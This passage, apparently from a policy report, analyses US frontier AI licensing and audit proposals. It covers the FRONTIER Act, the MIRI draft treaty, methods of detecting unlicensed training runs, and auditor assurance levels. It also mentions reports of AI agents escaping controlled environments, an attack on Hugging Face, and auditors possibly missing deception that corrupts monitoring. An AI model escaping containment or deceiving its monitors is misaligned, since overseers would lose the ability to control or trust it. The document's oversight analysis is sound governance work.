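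The power to block a release would fill that gap, and court review would partly address the worry about arbitrary decisions that arose after the government restricted Anthropic and OpenAI in June. The timing of the review matters. If the government had to win in court before a block took effect, the developer could release the model in the meantime, and a later victory would be useless if the model's weights could be downloaded. If the block took effect at once, a mistaken official could hold up a harmless product until a judge ruled.

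### After the November elections

When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, the Republican-controlled Congress was struggling to agree even on less sweeping rules, and the Los Angeles Times considered the bill unlikely to pass. In June, Trump had signed an executive order stating that the government would not require preclearance or permits for developing or distributing models, according to National Law Review's *Tug of War* (2026). The order set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes. The administration still made Anthropic suspend foreign access to two models that month, so the order did not prevent officials from restricting a release.

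Pressure for legislation had grown by September. ExecutiveGov reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending oversight bills, citing cases in which AI agents had escaped controlled environments. In November the Democrats won a majority in Congress. Wilkins reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted the party to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda on the first day, and that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was promoting the Sanders-Casar bill with its sponsors. Wilkins writes that the bill is gaining momentum, but most of its named supporters are progressives, and it is unclear whether moderate Democrats will join them.

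Pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce H.R. 10538 and S. 2938. Under the Senate's usual rules, a bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the practice of blocking a vote by prolonging debate. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Any law requiring federal permission that passes before 2029 therefore needs either his consent or many Republican votes.

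That favours bills closer to the earlier Senate proposals, which had Republican sponsors, over a ban that so far has no Republican sponsors. Members can also turn to the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) or to the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which a bipartisan group of House members released in June. According to National Law Review, the draft would require large developers to publish their risk procedures, report incidents and undergo outside audits, but would not require them to get permission.

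## Finding and stopping unlicensed training runs

A law that requires permission to train a model works only if developers apply. A company that feared a refusal could start the run without telling anyone. To detect the run, the authority would need evidence that the developer can't easily withhold, such as information about its chips, its electricity use or what its staff know.

### How many chips a run needs

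An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, can perform at most 990 trillion operations a second at a precision often used for training. Chips in a real run fall short of that, so suppose each one sustains 4 × 10^14, about 40% of the maximum. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so a run of 10^26 FLOP needs

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer with 100,000 chips would finish in about 29 days. One with 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years.

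| Chips | Power | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 290 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 7.9 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 79 years | 7.9 years | 290 days |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | 495 years | 50 years | 5 years |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, and the power column scales that estimate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 100,000 would cost roughly $3 billion.

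With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the authority can concentrate on governments, cloud companies and the richest developers. A patient developer could reach that threshold in under ten months with 10,000 chips, but would still have to spend $300 million on them. With the 10^25 threshold in H.R. 10538, a developer could reach the threshold in the same time with 1,000 chips, which cost about $30 million. Far more organisations could afford that, and better algorithms would add to their number.

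### Know-your-customer checks

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, so those companies are well placed to notice a large training run. Know-your-customer rules already require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious ones. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power.

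The government would first set a threshold in total operations, initially around the amount used to train GPT-4. Each cloud company would use the chip-hours in its billing records to add up each customer's computing. Warnings might come at 50% and 80% of the threshold. Before a customer crossed the threshold, the company would check the customer's registration, directors and real owners, and ask what the computing was for. It would report any customer that matched a high-risk profile, such as one with unclear funding or one that wanted far more compute than the leading models use. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

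In practice the company would often know much earlier, because an order for thousands of linked chips costs tens of millions of dollars and customers usually negotiate it with sales staff.

A developer could evade licensing by dividing its work among several accounts or cloud companies and staying below the threshold at each. Some American bank customers did something similar, splitting their money into smaller sums because banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day. Cloud companies could compare records to detect split workloads, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. Splitting a single run between distant data centres also makes training less efficient, because it works best on chips with fast connections. This obstacle is weakening, however, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that training spread over many small clusters is increasingly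 successful.

The scheme would also miss a developer that owns its data centres, since it is not a computing provider's customer. Egan and Heim suggest extending the duty to in-house computing, but the developer would then be checking itself. Enforcement matters too. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the bank reporting rules, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

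US policy adopted only part of the idea. A 2021 executive order told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify customers' identities as a defence against cyberattacks. President Biden's 2023 order called for a further rule requiring these companies to report foreign customers who were training large models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists reporting large foreign cloud jobs among US companies' duties, but the Commerce Department had only proposed the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order. Even if finished, the rule would not have covered an American developer renting chips in the US.

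### Chip registries and location checks

A registry would record who holds each advanced chip and where it is, starting at the factory. This is feasible for new chips because few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

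Chips already sold are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners, and 3% of those chips would be enough for a cluster of 100,000. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. The data centres Epoch had located held only 15% of the chips, though it had looked only for large data centres.

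A registry also needs a way to check that chips stay where their owners say they are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require such checks for exported chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the bill would accept inspections, sworn statements, or a location signal that each chip sends when it connects. The signal is the hardest of these to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found it was also the cheapest. The bill would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

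The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia, which belongs to the association, has not confirmed this. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, so it may soon become law.

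Location checks are useful against smuggling but do little to detect unlicensed training runs, because a chip can be where its owner declared it and still be part of such a run. A chip kept offline sends no signal, and older chips would need new firmware (built-in control software) that their owners might not install.

The bill also gives officials no way to switch off a chip they find in the wrong place. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year requiring every advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. If this worked, an authority could stop a run by withdrawing the licences of the chips involved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip security able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions could be ready within months.

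### Power and satellite images

Large clusters use a lot of electricity, which they give off as heat. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, mainly from their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. Finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year takes about 7,900 H100s, which draw roughly 10 MW, so satellites would probably find most sites that could do such a run alone. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only a tenth of the power, so satellites could miss a site built for it.

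An image can show that a data centre exists but not what it is computing, and a data centre that trains models may look much like one that runs a chatbot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. An operator could also hide chips in a building that already uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to aluminium smelters. A government could generate its own electricity out of sight, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

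More efficient chips will weaken the method. Chips' computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, chips five and a half years newer than the H100 could match a cluster of 100,000 H100s while drawing less than 10 MW.

### Workload records

To detect an undeclared run in a known data centre, the authority needs records of what the chips were doing, because neither satellites nor a registry would reveal it.

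Belfield proposes giving auditors anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. In one version, the auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. If a chip fails to answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Scher and colleagues propose that operators declare their workloads and inspectors rerun some of them to check the declarations. Network traffic can also help reveal training, because training with current methods moves far more data between chips than answering users' questions does.

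All of these records can be misleading. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run, so a customer's chip-hours may pass a threshold even if none of its models does. An operator could also claim that a training run was some other kind of work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a major AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. That would look suspicious, but a smaller lie might not. Some cloud services encrypt customers' work so that the provider can't inspect it. Training methods that need less communication would also make network traffic less informative.

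### Whistleblowers

Employees may know what a run is for and whether the company declared it. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Act would also require officials to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and bar employers from punishing the person who made it.

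The bill covers only export violations. An engineer who reported an unlicensed run on lawfully bought chips would get neither the reward nor the protection, so a licensing law would need to provide its own. Whistleblowing works best against large projects, which employ many people who might object. It is much less reliable against a small team chosen for its loyalty, or in a country that imprisons people who leak secrets.

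### The MIRI draft agreement

The November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) combines nearly all of these methods. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely.

The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the 3 × 10^24 used for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. It would also ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, a limit that covers any further training of existing models. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

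To get approval, a developer would hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute the run would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing, and the run could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for checkpoints and pause the run if the checkpoints showed worrying abilities.

The rules on chips are just as strict. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility, though its owner could keep using it remotely. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, have fast enough connections between them or work together over a network, so an owner couldn't avoid the rule just by dividing a cluster into networked parts. At the speed assumed in the table above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and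 colleagues estimate two years because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic.

Verification would proceed in several steps:

- Each country registers its clusters within 120 days, with locations and serial numbers where available, and updates the register at least every 90 days.
- Inspectors track new chips from the factory to a declared facility. Owners give 14 days' notice before moving any chip and wait for approval.
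- Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic show how operators use the chips. If inspectors can't verify the use, the operator must switch the hardware off.
- If a country suspects a hidden site, it can request a challenge inspection. The country where the site is located must grant access within 24 hours of the coalition's approval, up to 20 times a year.

The United States or China could block the last step, a challenge inspection, on its own territory, but a refusal would make the other suspicious. The council that approves these inspections begins with only those two members and decides by consensus.

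The deadlines also look optimistic. The treaty's text gives countries 120 days to find every cluster, but according to an appendix, the search for the smallest ones is expected to take two years. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be hard to find. They also estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, which would be missing from ordinary sales records.

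Scher and colleagues acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks. The world would give up the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and financial markets would lose money. Inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their power to monitor chips and researchers, though Scher and colleagues think an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training. They say this would normally be a bad idea but consider it necessary because such research would make the limits on compute ineffective. They accept these drawbacks because they regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as intolerable. Someone who thought the risk was far smaller, or that a short pause would be enough to deal with it, would have much less reason to agree.

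### An agency that permits frontier training

Belfield's plan would let the largest runs continue under supervision. Each country would adopt rules for runs above a threshold, which is currently 10^26 FLOP and would rise over time. Developers would submit a risk assessment before training and might later need approval. Auditors would check the largest data centres, and independent testers would examine models before release. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor whether each country enforced its rules.

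Belfield's proposal would be much easier to verify than the MIRI treaty. Inspectors would look for clusters of thousands of chips, which satellites can usually see, whereas the treaty requires them to find clusters of 17. Its agency would also supervise national regulators instead of sending inspectors from rival powers to approve individual runs.

The higher threshold makes the plan less protective, because a dangerous model trained with 10^25 FLOP would go unexamined. The plan would also allow the runs that Scher and colleagues most want to stop, if a regulator judged the risk acceptable. Belfield assumes that the most capable models will keep needing more compute. He accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or training across scattered sites became practical.

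### Moving training abroad

A common objection to licensing is that developers will train their models elsewhere. Egan and Heim accept that know-your-customer rules in the United States alone could push customers towards countries with looser rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Belfield has in mind a licensing law that covers a country's companies as well as its territory. An American developer could not escape such a law by renting a data centre overseas. The company itself would have to move abroad, or its staff would have to start a new one there.

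Even then it would need chips, which is the main reply to the objection. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each type of equipment that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries could import advanced chips only if the international agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. A developer would then gain little by moving, because any country with enough new chips would have similar rules.

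US export policy is narrower and aims mainly to keep advanced chips away from China. In January 2026 a House committee voted 42–2 for a bill requiring export licences for certain chips, although the administration had just decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped those sales, Eastland reports, and the December defence package includes further limits on sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. These measures control where hardware goes, regardless of whether the destination licenses training. A developer could comply with them and still move to a friendly country with plenty of chips and no licensing law.

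Making chip sales conditional on licensing would close that gap for new chips, but it would not affect the millions already installed around the world. China also has its own growing chip industry, and other countries would have more reason to build one if they expected to lose their supply. Renting out chips gives the supplying country more control than selling them. Egan and Heim point out that nobody can take back an exported chip, while a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time.

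## The FRONTIER Act and state audit laws

A government that licenses training runs has to find the runs and judge each application. It could license auditors instead. Developers could then train and release models without asking permission, but the largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor. Officials would judge the auditors' methods and revoke the licence of any that did poor work.

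The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, applies this idea to frontier models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party. It grew out of their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft also covered subjects such as workforce training and international standards, which the bill leaves out.

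### Three tiers of developer

The bill covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP from the first section would fall below this threshold. Above the threshold, a developer's duties depend on how much it earns and spends.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties | Outside check |
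|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model it deploys; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | None required |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework; register; report on risks from internal use every three months | Annual audit of whether it followed its framework |
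| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also respond in writing to the assessor's findings | The annual audit, plus continuing assessment of whether its framework and practices are adequate |

*Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers above it in the table.*

The figures are three-year totals for a company and its affiliates, so $5 billion in revenue is an average of about $1.7 billion a year. A developer enters a tier only if it passes both figures. A company that had spent $20 billion on its models but had not begun to sell them would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents, but no outsider would have to check its safety practices, even if it used all its models internally.

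A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the thresholds every two years and could raise them but not lower them. If better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with 10^25 operations, only Congress could extend the law to cover those models.

### Whether a company followed its framework, and whether the framework is any good

A safety framework under the bill is a company's written account of how it manages catastrophic risk. It must explain which abilities the company considers dangerous, how it tests for them, how it protects its model weights, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements, but much of the content would be the company's own.

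Suppose a framework commits a company to asking each new model 200 multiple-choice questions about dangerous pathogens and holding back any model that gets more than 90% right. An auditor could read the test logs, confirm that the latest model answered all 200 questions and scored 85%, and pass the company for following its framework. A different auditor could fail the company after asking whether a multiple-choice test can measure how much a model would help someone working in a laboratory, and why the limit is 90%.

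The annual audit for large developers covers only the first question. The auditor needs experience with frontier safety but not a licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor the records, systems and staff interviews the work requires, though it can require the auditor to read documents on site and take no notes. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions to protect, for example, trade secrets and public safety.

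Very large developers must also hire an independent verification organisation, or IVO, to answer the second question. The IVO's assessment covers internal use as well as released models. The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months, and it sends each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. A company therefore cannot suppress a bad report or ask for changes before officials see it. The company has 14 days to explain what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven more days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.

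The bill defines adequate protection as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. On the simplest reading, a model passes if

B > p × H

where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and H is the harm it would do. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits, and the catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in damage. The model would pass as long as the probability was below 2%. If the benefits were $100 billion, it could pass with a probability of almost 10%.

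This test allows more danger as models become more useful. Aviation rules instead set a fixed limit on the probability of a catastrophic failure. The bill also gives no method for valuing lives and does not specify whose benefits count, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A very large developer faces similar fines for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but the bill sets no fine for rejecting the IVO's advice. The bill does require the Under Secretary to write rules on when developers must take corrective action, which might fill that gap.

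A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a yearly statement of its identity, owners and contacts, and paying a fee. This registration duty resembles a licence, but the Under Secretary has no stated power to reject the statement because a model is dangerous. The fine for not filing is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

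### How the government would license assessors

An organisation applying to become an IVO would send the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would prescribe fixes and check them, how it would keep up with new models, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on the decision.

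The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO's plan proved misleading, if the IVO departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or if it lost its independence. Outdated methods would also be grounds for revocation, as would a finding that models the IVO had verified lacked adequate protection. In the last case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer had not carried out.

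Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed verification, supports this arrangement because it lets competing assessors improve their methods without waiting for Congress to amend a list of tests. Fathom also wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, which is harder for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents. If an inadequately protected model had a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, an IVO that approved it would have about a 90% chance of going five years without one, so officials would need another way to detect bad work.

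The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings or to check the risks after an incident. This check matters more because a licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless someone proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The immunity might persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it leaves the threat of losing a licence as the main reason to do careful work.

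### The power to stop a model

If an IVO concluded that a poorly protected model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary, but not the IVO, could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could also act without a referral, against a developer in any of the three tiers.

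The process would have two stages. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last up to 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger left no time. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide, and would have to justify the order. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. Anyone who disobeyed an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

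Courts could review a final order, but while an order was provisional they could intervene only on constitutional claims. A mistaken official could therefore keep a harmless model off the market for about six weeks before a judge heard most objections.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the order provided otherwise, later models trained largely on the original's outputs. A developer could not evade it by distilling the suspended model into a smaller one, even if training the smaller one took fewer than 10^26 operations.

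The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, the Commerce Department would have had to follow the procedure to restrict Anthropic's models for that reason. Officials could still act on other grounds, such as export control, so the protection against arbitrary decisions depends partly on whether they state their reasons honestly.

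### What the states require

California's SB 1047 contained an earlier version of the audit duty. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. From 2026, it would have required their developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would have checked compliance with the bill's safety duties, not only with a framework the company had written. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

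A year later he signed SB 53, which does not require audits. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to publish and follow a safety framework. They must explain how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to let the assessors publish their conclusions. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

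The state and federal tests cover somewhat different companies. A developer with $20 million in yearly revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would be in the federal bill's large tier but fall below the revenue threshold in both states. One with $600 million in yearly revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework under the state laws but not under the federal bill.

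Illinois went further than California and New York by passing SB 315, which requires annual independent audits starting in 2028. Utah came close to passing HB 286, which did not require audits but would have made developers publish safety plans if they trained models with more than 10^26 operations and had at least $500 million in yearly revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it.

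Two other California bills concern the auditors. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it in 2025, would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm its model caused. That protection would encourage developers to seek certification, but also to look for the body that granted it most easily. The federal bill instead makes assessment compulsory for the largest developers and gives the legal protection to the assessor.

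AB 1405, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed it in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors, with rules on conflicts of interest and a way to report misconduct. Customers could use the register to identify auditors, but it would not establish that the auditors' tests worked. Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary would make that judgement.

### Replacing or supplementing the state laws

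As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate the people and companies that use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. States could argue that the word "new" allows laws already in force to stay, although the sponsors clearly intended otherwise. AB 1405 might survive because it would regulate auditors rather than developers.

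The bill also sets no delay for its ban on state rules, but it would give a large developer a year after enactment to publish its federal framework and hire an auditor. If courts enforced the ban immediately, California could lose its power to require a framework, and federal law might not require one for up to a year.

The June draft would have frozen state AI laws for three years, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court to get state measures struck down. The bill's ban covers fewer subjects than the freeze would have, but it has no end date.

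Industry groups want a single national set of AI rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has estimated that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the cost of a few laws that apply only to frontier developers.

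On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the ban into a federal floor. States could keep laws that protected people better than the federal law, which would override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective. The comparison could be difficult because SB 315 requires audits of developers that the federal bill might not cover, but another part of a state's law might allow more than the federal 72 hours to report an incident. A court could reach different results depending on whether it compared the laws as a whole or one provision at a time.

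### Whether private assessors can do the job

Few organisations can assess a frontier developer, as the European Commission is already finding. The sponsors allowed for this shortage by giving very large developers up to a year to hire an IVO, starting when the first IVO with spare capacity is licensed. IVOs could also subcontract specialised work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how many IVOs existed and whether they could meet demand.

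Under these provisions, developers would not have to hire an assessor before one was available, but the assessments could be delayed for a long time. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Even if an IVO with spare capacity received its licence on the last day, a developer could wait until about 18 months after enactment to hire one. If no organisation qualified for a licence, the duty to hire one would never begin. The first compliance audits would be due sooner, since large developers must hire an auditor within a year of enactment.

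A shortage of customers could be harder to fix. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers, and some may not fall into the top tier. If all five needed a report every six months, there would be 10 regular reports a year. An IVO with two clients would lose half its customers if one left, which makes it hard to be both independent and competitive.

This strengthens the second common objection, that the developer chooses and pays its own assessor. Anthropic's framework suggests that the government could assign evaluators at random in important cases, but the FRONTIER Act leaves the choice to the company and does not stop it from replacing its IVO after a critical report. Supporters can answer that every IVO needs a licence, and that officials receive each report when the company does and can order another assessment if they distrust the findings. Those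 safeguards would be more likely to catch an IVO that hid a known problem than one that chose easy tests within an approved plan. Rules on how a developer may dismiss its IVO would help, and the Under Secretary could write them under the power to regulate conflicts of interest.

Fathom supports the bill but objects that the government should be able to make companies correct weaknesses early, before a catastrophe is imminent. For example, an IVO could report for two years that a company's protection against theft was poor, while the company kept replying with plans that the IVO considered inadequate. Publishing the findings would put pressure on the company, although redactions might hide the details. The Secretary could use the emergency power only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

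That condition may be easier to meet than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage from one incident. On a literal reading, a model that already poses such a risk meets the condition, even if the harm might be years away. A court could object that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless. A separate power to order specific fixes, with a lower standard of proof than suspension requires, would address Fathom's concern without relying on that ambiguity.

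Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues for review by the government instead of private assessors. Public reviewers would not depend on a developer's fees, and they could use classified information about weapons that a private firm might not have. One well-staffed office might also be able to do the work, since there are so few frontier developers. The government needs such an office even if it licenses private assessors, because the Under Secretary must understand the science well enough to approve every part of an IVO's plan.

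Private assessors may pay better than government, try different methods and survive a change of administration. The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June showed that officials can act without published standards. The FRONTIER Act lets private firms assess the evidence while officials decide whether to stop a model. Giving private bodies a role in applying public law may still raise legal questions. Government reviewers could repeat some of the IVOs' tests, as the agency in *Certified Safe* would repeat the developer's. That would address much of the worry about independence without requiring enough officials to examine every company continuously.

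The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a separate bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would rely on the government alone, and only in emergencies. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no exception for testing and extends to internal use.

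### The bill in December 2026

The House referred H.R. 9925 to its energy and science committees the day it was introduced. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Like other pending bills, H.R. 9925 will lapse in early January unless it passes first.

Trahan is preparing a new version. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that it would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. By the end of November, she had published a summary but not the full text. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him. Lieu, who joins the House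 Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, also with a federal floor.

Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats, so a new bill would need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Those votes would be harder to find if the bill's Republican co-author had abandoned it.

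## How an embedded audit would be designed

The FRONTIER Act would let the licensed assessor choose the methods. Brundage and colleagues give the most detailed account of possible methods. They define a frontier AI audit as an outside check based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". It would cover deliberate misuse, behaviour the developer did not intend, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

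Embedded auditors would audit the company as a whole, because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the company's overall risk. Staff may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help carry it out when software links many steps together. A company that guards its public service well may also leave its training servers poorly protected.

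### Four levels of assurance

An audit's result means little unless readers know how hard the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Evidence the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
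| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training data and logs; computing records; past incidents; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; internal messages about safety; authority to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
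| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

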